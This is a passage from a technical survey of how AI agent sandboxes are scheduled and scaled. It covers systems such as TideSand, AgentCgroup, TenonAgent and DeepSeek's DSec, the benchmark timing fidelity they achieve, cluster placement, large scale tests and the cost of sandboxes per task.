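TideSand, Li and colleagues' system, also controls individual tool calls, but it adds ways to free memory and to recover from a wrong prediction. It relies on agents being unable to distinguish a delayed reply from a slow model. *ToolSched* makes the related point that the interface many agents use sets no deadline for returning a tool's result to the model. A host can therefore delay the start of a command without affecting the command's running time.

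#### Holding back a response

The operator changes one setting in the agent so that its requests to the model go through a proxy on the host. The proxy passes on the model's text, but when a tool call begins, it holds back the rest of the response. It then releases file reads and edits without waiting for processor capacity, but holds shell commands until the host has enough capacity to run them.

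To estimate how much processor capacity a command needs, TideSand takes the highest peak use among the sandbox's last three commands. If that is at least half of the sandbox's limit, TideSand reserves the full limit, so that a program able to use many cores gets them. Otherwise it reserves roughly the predicted amount. For a sandbox with no history, it uses the median for the host.

TideSand adds up measured processor use, the reservations of commands too new to show up in the measurements, and the waiting command's reservation. It releases the command if the total is at most 70% of the host's cores. It applies a similar rule to memory bandwidth, with a threshold of 80%.

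On the 64-core host in the earlier example, the processor threshold is 44.8 cores. Suppose the sandboxes are using 38 cores when three commands arrive:

1. The first comes from an agent whose recent commands peaked at three cores, so it reserves its full limit of four. The total is 42, and TideSand releases it.
2. The second has the same history. The first command has barely started and hardly shows in the measurements, but its reservation still counts, so the total would be 46. The second command waits.
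3. The third is likely to need only one core. The total would be 43, so TideSand releases it ahead of the second.

Without counting the reservation of the first command, TideSand would have released all three against the same free capacity.

#### Swapping idle memory

TideSand stops starting new sandboxes when expected memory use reaches 80% of the host's capacity, but existing ones can still use more memory. If memory use passes 90%, TideSand picks sandboxes that are waiting for the model, starting with those using the most memory, and has the kernel move 80% of their memory to disk.

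When the model's next tool call reaches the proxy, TideSand holds the response and has the kernel read the memory back from disk. The command starts afterwards, so its running time doesn't include this delay. TideSand swaps only when memory is short, because moving memory uses disk bandwidth that other commands may need.

#### Rolling back selected calls

Several commands may exceed their predictions at the same time, so TideSand saves a checkpoint of some sandboxes, including their files and running processes, while they wait for the model. It does this only if the coming command is likely to use at least half of its processor limit, the host is already fairly busy, and saving will take little time compared with the command.

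If processor use or memory traffic stays above 85% of capacity for three seconds, TideSand stops the checkpointed commands that most exceed their reservations. It later restores each affected sandbox to its state before the command. The agent sends its request to the model again, the proxy returns the same tool call, and the command runs once the server has capacity.

A checkpoint covers only the sandbox. If a command changed a remote database before TideSand stopped it, the change would remain and the command would run again. In Li and colleagues' tests, TideSand checkpointed fewer than 3% of calls and rolled back at most 0.44%, which added less than 2% to processor use.

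### What TideSand achieved

Li and colleagues tested TideSand on a physical server from Amazon Web Services with 64 Arm cores and 128 GB of memory. The sandboxes could use 56 cores and 112 GiB of memory, plus 64 GB of disk space for swapping. The researchers recorded Claude Code working with two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They then replayed the models' responses while running the tool calls for real, so that every system handled the same agent behaviour.

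| Benchmark | Tasks | Resources per task | Sandboxes and arrival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoTune (making algorithms faster) | 50 | 8 processors, 16 GB | 100, one every 15 seconds |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 50 | 2 to 16 processors, 4 to 16 GB | 400, one every 3 seconds |
| Terminal-Bench Science (data analysis and simulation) | 50 | 1 to 4 processors, 2 to 16 GB | 100, one every 15 seconds |

Li and colleagues compared TideSand with strict reservation, a port of AgentCgroup, and plain oversubscription. Plain oversubscription admits a sandbox whenever measured processor and memory use are both below a threshold, and does not intervene afterward. They describe this policy as similar to DeepSeek's.

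TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as strict reservation, with similar fidelity. Its fidelity was 7 to 44% higher than that of the other oversubscribing systems at about the same throughput. Fidelity here is the share of calls lasting at least a second that took less than 10% longer than the slowest of five runs with reserved resources. It excludes the time a command waits in TideSand's queue, but that wait would still count against an agent's overall time limit.

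Part of TideSand's gain over reservation comes from the tasks' generous resource settings. Reserving 8 processors and 16 GB for each AlgoTune task allows only seven sandboxes at once on this server. On Terminal-Bench Science, processor use under reservation averaged 23% over six hours, and memory use never exceeded a fifth of the memory available. An operator who had already lowered the reservations to match real use would gain less from TideSand.

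Plain oversubscription with an 80% threshold admitted all the Terminal-Bench Science sandboxes within the first hour. The processors then ran at 100% for the next hour while memory use and swapping rose. The threshold failed because newly admitted sandboxes were still using few resources when the host checked its load. TideSand kept processor use below 80% and memory use below 60% on the same workload.

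Holding back responses accounts for most of TideSand's fidelity. When Li and colleagues tested each mechanism alone on AlgoTune, holding came close to the full system's fidelity but completed fewer calls. Swapping alone and rollback alone were only slightly better than plain oversubscription. An operator could therefore start with the proxy and add swapping and rollback later.

#### The effect on AlgoTune scores

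AlgoTune scores an agent's program by its speed, so the effects of low fidelity are visible in the scores. Li and colleagues rescored each of 32 finished solutions under different policies, without changing the code.

| Policy | Average change in score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reservation, second run | +1% | 5% |
| TideSand | −4% | 14% |
| Plain oversubscription | +77% | 278% |

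The headline claim that TideSand reduces the error 19-fold is based on average errors of 77% without it and 4% with it. With only 32 tasks and a standard deviation of 278%, the 77% could easily be off by 50 points or more. The stronger evidence is that scores for the same code varied about 20 times as much under plain oversubscription as under TideSand.

Contention can raise a score as well as lower it, for example by slowing the reference program that a solution is timed against. A researcher comparing two models under plain oversubscription might therefore see a large improvement in the worse one. The test also leaves out the different choices a live agent would have made after seeing distorted times during its work.

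### AgentCgroup: a limit for each command

TideSand controls when a command starts, while AgentCgroup, a controller that Zheng and colleagues proposed after measuring Claude Code, mainly controls how much memory a command uses while it runs.

A wrapper around the shell gives each command its own control group. Before running a command, the agent can set an environment variable to indicate whether it expects the command to need a lot of memory, as a test suite might, or only a little. The wrapper turns this hint into a soft memory limit. When memory runs short, code in the kernel delays low-priority commands that exceed their limits and freezes them if necessary, with killing a process as the last resort.

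If a command still fails, the wrapper adds a message to the command's output with the peak memory use and a suggestion to reduce the scope of the work. An agent that had run the full test suite might then run only the relevant tests. This directly addresses blind retries, but Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested it with live agents.

The AgentCgroup test replayed the memory use of three recorded agents, one of them high-priority, at 50 times normal speed on a small machine with a modified Linux kernel. Together the agents needed about 1,233 MB but were limited to 1,100 MB. Without AgentCgroup, the kernel killed one of the low-priority processes. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority one took 2.8% longer. In a second test with a 1,300 MB limit, the slowest 5% of the high-priority agent's memory requests took at least 50 ms with AgentCgroup and at least 71 ms without it.

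Two later studies found much worse results at larger scale. In Li and colleagues' tests, AgentCgroup's throughput was close to that of the most aggressive plain oversubscription, and only 52 to 84% of its tool calls met the fidelity standard. Slowing a command down may keep it from being killed, but it also makes any measurement the command takes unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues found that a batch of scientific tasks took 293 minutes with AgentCgroup and 8 minutes with their own system, on a virtual machine with four processors and 8 GB of memory. They gave low-demand tasks a soft limit of 400 MB. A task that legitimately needed more kept hitting the limit, and the kernel kept reclaiming memory that the task needed again almost immediately. A higher limit avoided this but no longer prevented the host from running out of memory.

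Neither study tested AgentCgroup exactly as designed. AgentCgroup sets a limit for each command and lets the agent revise its hint. Zhang and colleagues instead classified whole tasks in advance. Li and colleagues had to apply the limits to the whole sandbox, and they simulated the revised hint by raising the limit after 30 seconds of throttling. The results are good evidence against fixed soft limits, but weaker evidence on whether agents can predict and adjust their own memory use.

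### TenonAgent: removing idle sandboxes

TenonAgent, Zhang and colleagues' system, goes further than swapping by deleting an idle sandbox and building a new one when the agent needs it. This works if the conversation with the model and the record of completed steps are stored outside the sandbox, and everything else the agent needs is in files.

When an action ends and memory is short, TenonAgent takes these steps:

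1. It blocks the next action and checks that every process from the last one has ended.
2. It copies the files in designated directories to permanent storage.
3. It writes a recovery record that identifies the task, the saved files and the base environment.
4. It deletes the sandbox.

If any of the first three steps fails, TenonAgent keeps the sandbox. To resume after a deletion, it starts a new sandbox from the same base, restores the files and checks them before running the next action. An agent doesn't qualify for this process if it has left a test server running or depends on variables in an open shell. Neither would a setup that runs all of Claude Code inside the container, because deleting the container would also delete the runtime.

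In live runs on SWE-bench, 93.4% of the points between actions met these conditions, and on ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data-analysis tasks, all of them did. In an average SWE-bench run, TenonAgent removed sandboxes 397 times and freed 33.6 GiB in total. Removing and rebuilding them took 805 seconds, so each removal took about 2 seconds and freed 87 MiB. On ScienceAgentBench, the figures were about 4.3 seconds and 71 MiB. Task accuracy was about the same with and without TenonAgent.

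Given that overhead, removal makes sense only when memory is scarce. TenonAgent therefore adjusts its behaviour to the amount of free memory, after allowing for the extra memory that running actions are likely to need.

| Memory state | Idle sandboxes | New actions | Running sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green: plenty free | Kept, unless a long wait would repay removal | Start if they fit | All run |
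| Yellow: getting short | Removed, largest first | Start if they fit | Only a few may grow at once |
| Red: nearly full | Removed, largest first | Wait | At most one may grow |

TenonAgent stops a sandbox's memory use from growing by withholding processor time, since a program that isn't running can't request memory. This doesn't free memory the program already has, so TenonAgent also needs to remove idle sandboxes.

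Zheng and colleagues argue that agents' memory bursts are too fast for a controller outside the kernel. TenonAgent makes decisions outside the kernel every 100 milliseconds and keeps some memory free to cover the delay. At the fastest growth Zheng and colleagues measured, about 3 GB per second, a sandbox could take about 300 MB between two decisions. On an 8 GB host with the default settings, the red state covers the last 1 GB, enough for about three such sandboxes at once. When Zhang and colleagues made the yellow and red ranges much smaller, some tasks ran out of memory.

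#### Tests with synchronised bursts

Zhang and colleagues submitted batches of recorded tasks over ten seconds and increased the number of tasks until their combined peak memory was 8.6 times the host's memory. One version of the test used different tasks, and the other used identical tasks so that their memory use would peak at the same time. Without any control, the host ran out of memory and many tasks failed or timed out. With TenonAgent, all the identical tasks finished without failure at every load tested.

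The figure of 8.6 counts every task submitted, including those TenonAgent had not yet allowed to run, and is calculated as if each task always needed its peak. In a related test with 8 GB of memory, at most 34 agents were active at once, and use peaked at 7.4 GB. TenonAgent handled the burst by spreading it over time, so if work kept arriving at the same rate, the queue would keep growing.

TenonAgent helps more when memory is scarce. With four processors and 8 GB of memory, a batch of ScienceAgentBench tasks took 7.9 minutes with TenonAgent and 43.4 minutes without it, largely because failed tasks had to start again. On simulated training rollouts with eight processors and 16 GB, the times were 9.3 minutes with it and 9.6 without. Faster models would also make removing idle sandboxes from memory less useful, because each sandbox would be idle for less time between actions.

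Removing and rebuilding sandboxes can overload the disk. TenonAgent allows two such operations at a time, and a higher limit made batches slower and caused some timeouts. Rebuilding was still worthwhile in one test, where keeping sandboxes in memory at all times made the batch take 45% longer and two tasks ran out of memory.

### What the systems need to know and what agents still share

A system with more information about an agent's next step can divide the server's resources among sandboxes more precisely, but it also depends more on how the agent works.

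| System | What it needs to know about the agent | What the operator has to provide | What sandboxes still compete for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's platform | Whether its work is urgent, and when its training job pauses | Priority classes and signals from the training system | Shared cache, memory bandwidth, clock speed |
| TideSand | When model calls begin and end, which tools it calls, and its recent processor use | A proxy between the agent and the model | Shared cache, memory bandwidth |
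| AgentCgroup | When each shell command begins and ends, its priority and, optionally, its expected memory use | A shell wrapper and a modified kernel | Shared cache, memory bandwidth, disk |
| TenonAgent | The type of the next action, the task's history, and which files must survive | A runtime outside the sandbox and permanent storage for files | Processor time, memory bandwidth, disk |

TideSand's proxy works with an unmodified Claude Code, but it needs access to the traffic between the agent and the model. An operator who rents out sandboxes may not be able to require customers to give that access. DeepSeek's priority classes work without it, but they can't stop two ordinary agents from starting heavy commands at the same time.

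Memory bandwidth is a problem for all four. A program that processes large arrays can saturate the connection to memory and slow down every other program on the processor, even if it uses few cores and stays within its memory limit. TideSand measures this traffic and holds back new commands when it is high, but it can't guarantee each sandbox a share. Li and colleagues found no suitable ready-made way to do this, and give that as a reason perfect fidelity was hard to achieve. Huang and colleagues consider the remaining interference tolerable for DeepSeek's work and don't try to control it.

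Reserving hardware is still the safest choice for a task whose result depends on exact timing, and an operator can limit the reservation to the parts of the task that need it. DeepSeek does this for graphics-processor code. It compiles programs on ordinary processors, then gives each benchmark exclusive use of an isolated part of a graphics processor. An operator of coding agents could oversubscribe the host for editing and testing but run the final scoring on reserved cores. The scores would then be reliable, although the times the agent measured while working might still have misled it.

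## Running sandboxes across a cluster

An operator with many servers also has to choose a server for each new sandbox, send later commands to that server, and remove sandboxes nobody needs any more. Huang and colleagues describe how DeepSeek's platform, DSec, handles a request from start to finish.

### One request through DSec

Suppose a training program needs a container with four processor cores, 4,096 MB of memory and access to the Python package registry.

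1. The program calls DeepSeek's client library, which sends the request to the API server, the only way into the sandboxes' network.
2. The identity service authenticates the caller and checks its permissions.
3. The placement engine chooses a server, using health and load figures from a service called the watcher.
4. The API server forwards the request to the edge, the management program on the chosen server. The edge checks the server's current capacity and rejects the request if there is too little.
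5. If there is enough, the edge prepares the storage, applies the network rules and starts the container.
6. A proxy inside the container connects to the edge. Each command then goes through the API server, the edge and the proxy to a shell session.
7. The program stops the sandbox when the task ends. If the program crashes first, the edge removes the sandbox when its time limit expires.

The sample request from Huang and colleagues sets an idle limit of 300 seconds. A short limit frees memory sooner after a crash, but it could remove a sandbox whose agent is waiting for a slow reply from the model.

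An operator who builds a similar platform needs all of these parts:

| Part | What it does | What it has to store |
|---|---|---|
| API server | Carries all requests and commands | Nothing about individual sandboxes |
| Identity service | Checks callers, permissions and quotas | Users, projects and limits |
| Placement engine | Chooses a server | Its own latest placements |
| Watcher | Collects health and load figures | Current figures, which it can collect again |
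| Edge, one per server | Creates, monitors and removes sandboxes | The state of that server's sandboxes |
| Proxy and shell programs, in each sandbox | Run commands and return their output | Open shell sessions |
| Shared storage | Supplies image files | All images |

The API server, placement engine and watcher store so little that an operator can add or replace copies without a long recovery. Each sandbox's identifier includes the server it runs on, so any copy of the API server can forward a command without looking up the sandbox in a database. DeepSeek regularly resets its clusters to check that it can rebuild these services from their configuration files alone.

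The identity service has to handle agents as well as people. An agent that starts other agents can create a subproject for them and give it part of its own quota. It can't grant permissions it doesn't have or exceed its parent project's limits.

### The size of one unit

DeepSeek divides its servers into groups called scale units. One unit has about 160 servers, with 30,000 processor cores and 250 TB of memory between them. It creates about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, and at its peak about 380,000 are live at once.

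Three million sandboxes a day is an average of 35 per second, but the unit has to handle bursts of more than 5,000 per second, over 140 times the average. At 5,000 per second, a job that requests 32,000 sandboxes takes at least six seconds to get them all.

The number of live sandboxes also varies widely. If each lasted 17 minutes, about the median for DeepSeek's containers, an average of 36,000 would be live at once, a tenth of the peak. The true average must be higher because some sandboxes last for hours, but the peak is probably still several times the average.

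### Why a central scheduler becomes a bottleneck

A strongly consistent scheduler keeps one authoritative record of which server has which sandbox and uses the latest version for every decision. In *Scaling to 1 million concurrent sandboxes in seconds*, Weld and Adams explain why this design limited their platform at Modal, a company that rents out sandboxes, and why Kubernetes has the same problem.

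In Kubernetes, containers run in units called Pods. The API server writes each new Pod to a central database called etcd. The scheduler then chooses a server for the Pod, and the API server writes that choice to etcd. The chosen server can start the Pod only after this second write, and later changes to the Pod require more writes. By default, the scheduler handles one Pod at a time, so a rate of 5,000 Pods per second would leave 0.2 milliseconds per decision.

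Every server also writes to etcd regularly to confirm that the server is working. If 50,000 servers do this every ten seconds, etcd has to handle 5,000 writes per second even when no one is creating sandboxes. An operator can't easily spread these writes over several databases, because etcd has no built-in way to divide its data.

Modal's earlier platform scheduled sandboxes in parallel, but it wrote to a single Postgres database twice for each one, first when a user requested the sandbox and again when the platform assigned it to a server. Creating a million sandboxes in a minute would have required over 33,000 writes per second.

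Which of these loads matters more depends on how many sandboxes fit on a server. Weld and Adams expect a million sandboxes to need many tens of thousands of machines. At DeepSeek's peak density of about 2,400 sandboxes per server, a million would need about 420 servers. Modal's machines are probably smaller, and its customers may use more of the resources they request. Because Modal needs more machines, regular status reports are a serious load for it, while DeepSeek's main difficulty is the rate at which it creates sandboxes.

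Modal and DeepSeek no longer use a central record when creating a sandbox. Modal runs many scheduling servers, each with a recent copy of the load figures in memory. A scheduling server picks a machine and contacts it directly, and the machine accepts the sandbox if it has room. Modal saves most of the permanent records afterwards. DeepSeek runs several independent copies of its placement engine, which don't coordinate with one another.

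Several schedulers can place sandboxes using outdated information about the cluster because sandboxes rarely depend on where other sandboxes run. The main danger is that two schedulers assign the same free memory to different sandboxes. A server can prevent this by checking its own capacity before it accepts a sandbox. Outdated information then causes only retries and uneven loads.

### Choosing from a small sample

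DSec's placement engine first excludes servers that are unhealthy or lack the required hardware. It then picks a few of the remaining servers at random and chooses the least loaded of them.

Choosing the least loaded server in the whole cluster would overload that server when the load figures are outdated. If the figures are one second old and 5,000 requests arrive during that second, all 5,000 would go to the same server. If the engine instead compares two random servers for each request and picks the less loaded one, the least loaded of 160 servers appears in one comparison out of 80. It receives about 63 requests, twice the average of 31.

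Sampling also spreads sandboxes more evenly than purely random placement. If a job's 32,000 sandboxes go to 160 servers at random, the average server gets 200 and the fullest gets about 240. If each sandbox instead goes to the less loaded of two randomly sampled servers, and the load figures are up to date, the fullest gets only a few more than 200. Real results fall in between because the figures are never fully up to date.

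DeepSeek reduces the error by having each copy of the placement engine add its own recent placements to the watcher's figures. Each copy's figures still leave out the other copies' latest placements, so the edge makes the final decision. If it rejects a sandbox, the placement engine tries another server.

Retries add little work while most servers have room. If the engine tries servers at random, a request needs an average of 1.1 attempts when one server in ten is full and ten attempts when nine in ten are full. An operator therefore has to keep some spare capacity or make new requests wait when the cluster is nearly full.

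### Overflow to rented machines

Cloud machines can provide spare capacity for short peaks. When the load on DeepSeek's own servers exceeds 80%, the placement engine sends some new sandboxes to rented virtual machines, which run the same container software.

The main obstacle to running sandboxes in the cloud is getting the images there. DeepSeek's engineers examined which files containers read and found that a deduplicated 30 TB set of images covered 70% of container tasks. They copy this set to a cloud file system in advance. A container task can run in the cloud only if the set includes all the images it needs. Other tasks, including those that use microVMs, stay on DeepSeek's own servers.

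In one unit, 200 rented machines take about 30% of the overflow at peak times. Missing images probably don't explain all of the other 70%, since most container tasks qualify. The number of rented machines may also limit how much they take. Huang and colleagues don't say what the machines cost or compare how fast tasks run on them, so their account doesn't show how much DeepSeek saves by renting.

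### Keeping agents' work when training stops

When other work interrupts one of DeepSeek's training jobs, an agent may be halfway through a long task, with edited files and installed packages in its sandbox.

In earlier versions of the system, the program that ran the agent's loop was part of the training job. An interruption ended that program but not the sandbox, so the restored program's record could be missing commands that the sandbox had already run. If the record had 20 commands and the sandbox had run 23, repeating the last three might do damage, such as adding the same line to a file twice. DeepSeek therefore kept a log of commands and returned the recorded results of finished ones instead of running them again.

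Since DeepSeek-V4.1, the agent's loop has also run on DSec. One sandbox contains the agent program and its tools, and a separate worker container manages that sandbox and communicates with the training job. When the job restarts, it reconnects to the worker container and continues. This avoids replaying commands but requires an extra container for every rollout. DSec can pause the sandboxes during the interruption to free their memory.

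Some training systems accept losing a limited number of attempts instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a fault that disabled several racks of GPUs during training. The run lost about 7% of the groups of attempts in a batch, which the developers considered acceptable for a fault of that size.

### Building on Kubernetes

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* explains that DeepSeek chose its own placement engine over Kubernetes because agent sandboxes don't need strong consistency across the cluster. Other organisations keep Kubernetes but reduce the work done by each control plane, the group of central services, including etcd and the scheduler, that manages a cluster.

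Reflection, the company that trained Beam, runs each sandbox as a Kubernetes Pod. It created sandboxes too fast for one control plane, so it spread them over more than 20 clusters in two clouds and four regions. A gateway routes each request to a cluster, whose scheduler assigns the sandbox to a server.

The gateway tries to send repeated attempts at the same task to the same cluster. It computes a number from the task's image and identifier, and uses it to put the eligible clusters in a fixed order for that task. It then picks the first cluster that isn't too heavily loaded. If that cluster rejects the request before creating a Pod, the gateway tries the next one.

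This makes it more likely that a cluster already has the image, although Reflection has not measured the improvement. Within a cluster, Kubernetes also favors placing sandboxes on servers that have the image, so attempts at the same task may share a server. That makes simultaneous bursts more likely. DeepSeek has less reason to group attempts this way because all its servers load images from the same fast storage.

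Reflection can also reserve clusters for important jobs or test a new feature on a few of them. To retire a cluster, it stops sending new sandboxes there and waits for the existing ones to finish. However, its engineers have to monitor and upgrade more than 20 control planes.

Agent Sandbox is an open-source project that lets Kubernetes manage sandboxes as a distinct type of object. Shruti Nair, who created its software development kit at Google, describes the limits of running agents on Kubernetes in the abstract of *Session-Tenant Compute & Sandbox Density with AX & Substrate* (2026), a QCon AI talk planned for 16 December. Keeping one Pod running for each agent session wastes resources while the agent waits, and creating and deleting Pods too often overloads the control plane. Software updates that replace Pods one after another also cut off active sessions.

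Google's response is Agent Substrate, another open-source system. When an agent starts waiting for a model or a person, the system saves the agent's memory and files in a snapshot, which takes about 460 ms. It later restores the session into a sandbox from a warm pool in under 200 ms. Neither step goes through the Kubernetes control plane.

According to the abstract, this frees 92% of memory and allows ten times as many sessions. The tenfold figure seems high for most agents. The abstract puts the share of time that sessions are idle at 50 to 95%. If a session needs all its memory while active and 8% of it while idle, its average use is:

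Average memory = (1 − i) + 0.08 × i

Here i is the share of time the session is idle. At 50%, the average is 54% of the full amount, so a server could hold about 1.9 times as many sessions. At 95%, it could hold about 7.9 times as many. A tenfold increase would require sessions to be idle about 98% of the time. Short waits add little capacity because saving and restoring a session takes about 0.66 seconds in total.

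### Measured results and announced capacity

Companies give much larger numbers for what their platforms can support than for what they have run. Venkatapathy and Jnagal (2026) explain in *Agent Compute Engine deep dive* that Google built its Agent Compute Engine because existing computing services were not designed for "hundreds of millions" of agents. That number is a design goal, not a count of agents it has run.

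Tensorlake's *How we got to 5,000,000 sandboxes per project* announces that the company now offers customers the capacity to start five million sandboxes in a single project. Its previous scheduler reached its limit at about 12,000 per project.

DeepSeek's largest figure comes from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, which reports that training the model raised demand to "millions of concurrent sandbox instances" but doesn't give a peak count or the number of scale units. At 380,000 sandboxes per unit, two million would need six units, or about 960 servers. This is plausible because DeepSeek runs several units, but the reported demand may include requests that were still waiting.

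Modal ran a million sandboxes at once to demonstrate its new platform. It created them in under a minute, and the median sandbox was ready to run a user's code in less than half a second. Weld and Adams attribute most of the total time to the benchmark program, so the platform may create sandboxes faster than this result shows.

| Platform | Sandboxes or agents at once | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
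| DeepSeek, one unit | About 380,000 | Peak in production |
| DeepSeek, V4.1 training | Millions | Demand, without an exact count |
| Modal, new platform | 1 million | The company's own demonstration |
| Modal, existing platform | Up to 50,000 per customer | Supported limit |
| Tensorlake | 5 million per project | Announced capacity |
| Google Agent Compute Engine | Hundreds of millions | Design goal |

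### Testing 100,000 sandboxes at once

ComputeSDK, which benchmarks sandbox providers, organised an independent test of this kind in June 2026. In *What 100,000 concurrent sandboxes has taught us so far*, its founder, Snelling (2026), describes how the team first had to keep its own equipment from distorting the measurements.

In the first version, one virtual machine created up to 10,000 sandboxes. All the requests went through one network connection and one program, which reached their limits before the providers did. The team then divided the work among about 1,000 virtual machines, with roughly 100 sandboxes each, because the machines would again have affected the results if each had run more sandboxes, and running fewer on each would have meant managing many more machines.

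The early tests also deleted each sandbox soon after creating it, so they measured how fast a provider could create sandboxes but not how many it could keep running. In the final design, every machine keeps its sandboxes alive until the whole test reaches its peak, then checks them again. This identifies sandboxes that start correctly but fail before the second check, which the earlier tests would have counted as successes.

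A test of this size needs its own system for collecting data. The team couldn't log in to 1,000 machines to find out why a run had failed, so each machine sends its logs and results to permanent storage.

ComputeSDK's published results confirm that each provider held 100,000 live sandboxes. In its earlier announcement, *Scale Invitational 2026*, ComputeSDK had also promised start-up times and success rates. The results include times, but ComputeSDK warns that only the number of live sandboxes is free of other influences. Some failures may have come from account limits or from the test sending more than 100,000 requests.

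The test machines may be another source of error. For Modal, ComputeSDK numbered the requests from 0 to 107,939 but recorded only 106,540 successes, which leaves 1,400 missing. Each test machine handled up to 140 sandboxes, so this is exactly ten machines' worth. The results page divides the requests into three groups, and the number missing from each is also a multiple of 140. Unrelated failures of individual sandboxes would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so ten test machines may have failed or lost their results, or Modal may have blocked all their requests.

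Start-up times are hard to compare because providers report a sandbox as created at different stages. On Modal, the creation call took a median of 0.27 seconds, and the first command took another 1.24 seconds. On E2B, ComputeSDK measured about 0.6 seconds for the call and 0.32 seconds for the command. Modal's creation call was faster, but E2B looks faster at providing a usable sandbox.

Northflank, another participant, reports that it reached 100,000 live sandboxes in 24 seconds, each with one virtual processor. The test's only command printed a program's version number, so the test shows that providers can create and hold 100,000 sandboxes, but not that 100,000 agents could run builds in them at an acceptable speed.

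### Failures that appear at scale

A fault that affects one sandbox in a million would hardly matter to a developer with ten agents. At 3 million sandboxes a day, the same fault occurs about three times a day, and someone has to find the cause or automate the recovery.

Removing one bottleneck can also expose another. Modal's new schedulers sent containers to machines so quickly that many containers were setting up their networks at once. Linux uses a lock to allow only one such change at a time, so some containers took tens of seconds to start. Weld and Adams changed the network setup, but they still attribute many of the slowest starts to competition for the lock and for the network.

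Sandboxes can also cause problems when many end at once. Modal's earlier platform ran a clean-up process for each finished sandbox, and unprocessed events piled up when many finished together. Its new platform combines messages about many sandboxes into a single message.

If a program requests a sandbox and the reply is lost, it may send the request again and end up with two sandboxes, one of them unused. Northflank therefore advises operators to make creation and deletion safe to repeat. If 1% of DeepSeek's daily sandboxes were left behind and had no time limit, 30,000 would accumulate each day.

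Ordinary output can fill shared storage. One of DeepSeek's agents ran `yes`, a command that prints the same line until someone stops it. The platform saved the output for the training program to read later, and the file grew to tens of gigabytes. Operators need to limit saved output as well as the sandbox's own disk.

Servers become harder to update because some agents are always in the middle of a task. A few sandboxes last for hours, so an operator who waits for every sandbox on a server to finish may wait that long before updating it. Restarting sooner would destroy the agents' work unless the platform can save and restore their sandboxes.

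A fault in a shared service can affect every experiment that uses it. DeepSeek limits this by dividing its servers into scale units, so a job that uses too much memory can't exhaust the servers in another unit. DeepSeek also separates users within the cluster, which limits the damage from a kernel crash but leaves some servers less full than they could be.

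## Working out the cost per task

For a single task, the cost of the sandbox is:

Sandbox cost = hours allocated × (CPUs × CPU price + GB × memory price) ÷ oversubscription gain + storage + idle warm capacity + staff share

The oversubscription gain is the number of sandboxes a server holds, divided by the number it could hold if it reserved each one's full allocation. A customer who pays a service for allocated resources has a gain of 1, because the service keeps any savings from oversubscription. The staff share is the annual cost of the people who run the sandboxes, divided by the number of tasks that year. Model tokens are a separate term, since an agent would use roughly as many without a sandbox.

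Storage costs matter mostly to operators who run few tasks. The hosting company Vercel charges $0.08 a month per GB for snapshots, so storing the 605 GB of SWE-bench Verified images would cost $48 a month. That is about 10 cents a task for someone who runs the 500 tasks once a month, and a tenth of a cent for someone who runs them a hundred times. Idle warm capacity costs 0.03 cents per request for the smaller pool worked out earlier for Amazon's training runs, and half a cent for the larger one.

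### Paying for a sandbox that waits

E2B charges for the processors and memory a customer allocates, whether or not the agent uses them (*How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?*). Four virtual processors and 8 GB of memory cost $0.33 an hour, so an eight-minute task costs 4.4 cents. If tools run for two of those minutes, the other six, spent waiting for the model, cost 3.3 cents. If a slower model doubled the wait, the task would take 14 minutes and cost 7.7 cents, even though the agent ran the same commands.

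Vercel charges for processor time only while code is running, but for memory during the whole session. In one of its examples, a half-hour build-and-test session uses four processors and 8 GB of memory, and the processors are 10% busy. The processor time costs 2.6 cents and the memory 8.5 cents, so memory makes up 77% of the bill.

Keeping a sandbox running while it waits for a person can cost more than the model's tokens. *TraceLab* puts the tokens for a coding session at $9.70 on average but $0.61 at the median, because a few very long sessions raise the average. At E2B's rates, $0.61 pays for 1.8 hours of a sandbox this size, so a developer who leaves a median session's sandbox running through a two-hour meeting pays more for the sandbox than for the model. Pausing the sandbox avoids this, since E2B doesn't charge for paused sandboxes.

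### Sandbox and token costs on Terminal-Bench 4.0

Li and colleagues ran three OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 at maximum reasoning effort, leaving out tasks that need a graphics processor, and split the total cost into tokens and sandboxes. The last two columns below are estimates, made by applying TideSand's throughput gains of 3.8 to 10 times over strict reservation to the sandbox cost.

| Model | CPU and memory, share of total cost | Sandbox cost per dollar of tokens | Share with a gain of 3.8 | Share with a gain of 10 |
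|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 16.4% | $0.20 | 5% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.5% | $0.50 | 12% | 5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.2% | $2.88 | 43% | 22% |

Luna's high sandbox share comes mainly from its cheap tokens, which cost a twentieth as much as GPT-6 Sol's in Li and colleagues' price list. If the two models differed only in token price, the sandbox share would rise from 16.4% for Sol to about 80% for Luna, close to the measured 74.2%.

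Li and colleagues don't give the CPU and memory prices behind these shares, or say whether they charged each task for its full allocation or only for what it used. The paper compares token prices with the list prices of Fargate, the AWS container service, so the shares may well use those prices and full allocations. If they do, an operator who oversubscribes can expect something like the figures in the last two columns. If the shares reflect actual use instead, they already include most of that saving. The gains also come from recordings of other models.

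### Token prices and CPU prices

Li and colleagues expect the sandbox share to grow because token prices are falling and CPU prices are not. They took the October 2026 list prices of models that score at least 50% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and grouped the models by release date. The cheapest model from November 2025 costs $4.50 per million tokens, and the cheapest from July 2026 costs $0.111, about a fortieth as much. Fargate's rates stayed the same over the period.

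The two models at the ends of that comparison aren't equally good. Gemini 3 Pro, the only qualifying model from November, scores 73.9%, while July's Ling 3.0 Flash scores 50.2%. But the conclusion still holds if the later model must score at least as well, because GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August, scores 84.3% and costs $0.119. The price calculation is less reliable. It assumes three input tokens for every output token and ignores the discount for context the model has already read, though *TraceLab* found that rereading such context accounts for 59.5% of coding agents' token spending.

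People who always use the strongest model have not seen a similar fall in price. By the same measure, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra cost $20 per million tokens, more than four times as much as Gemini 3 Pro. The sandbox is probably still a small part of the bill for users of the first two models.

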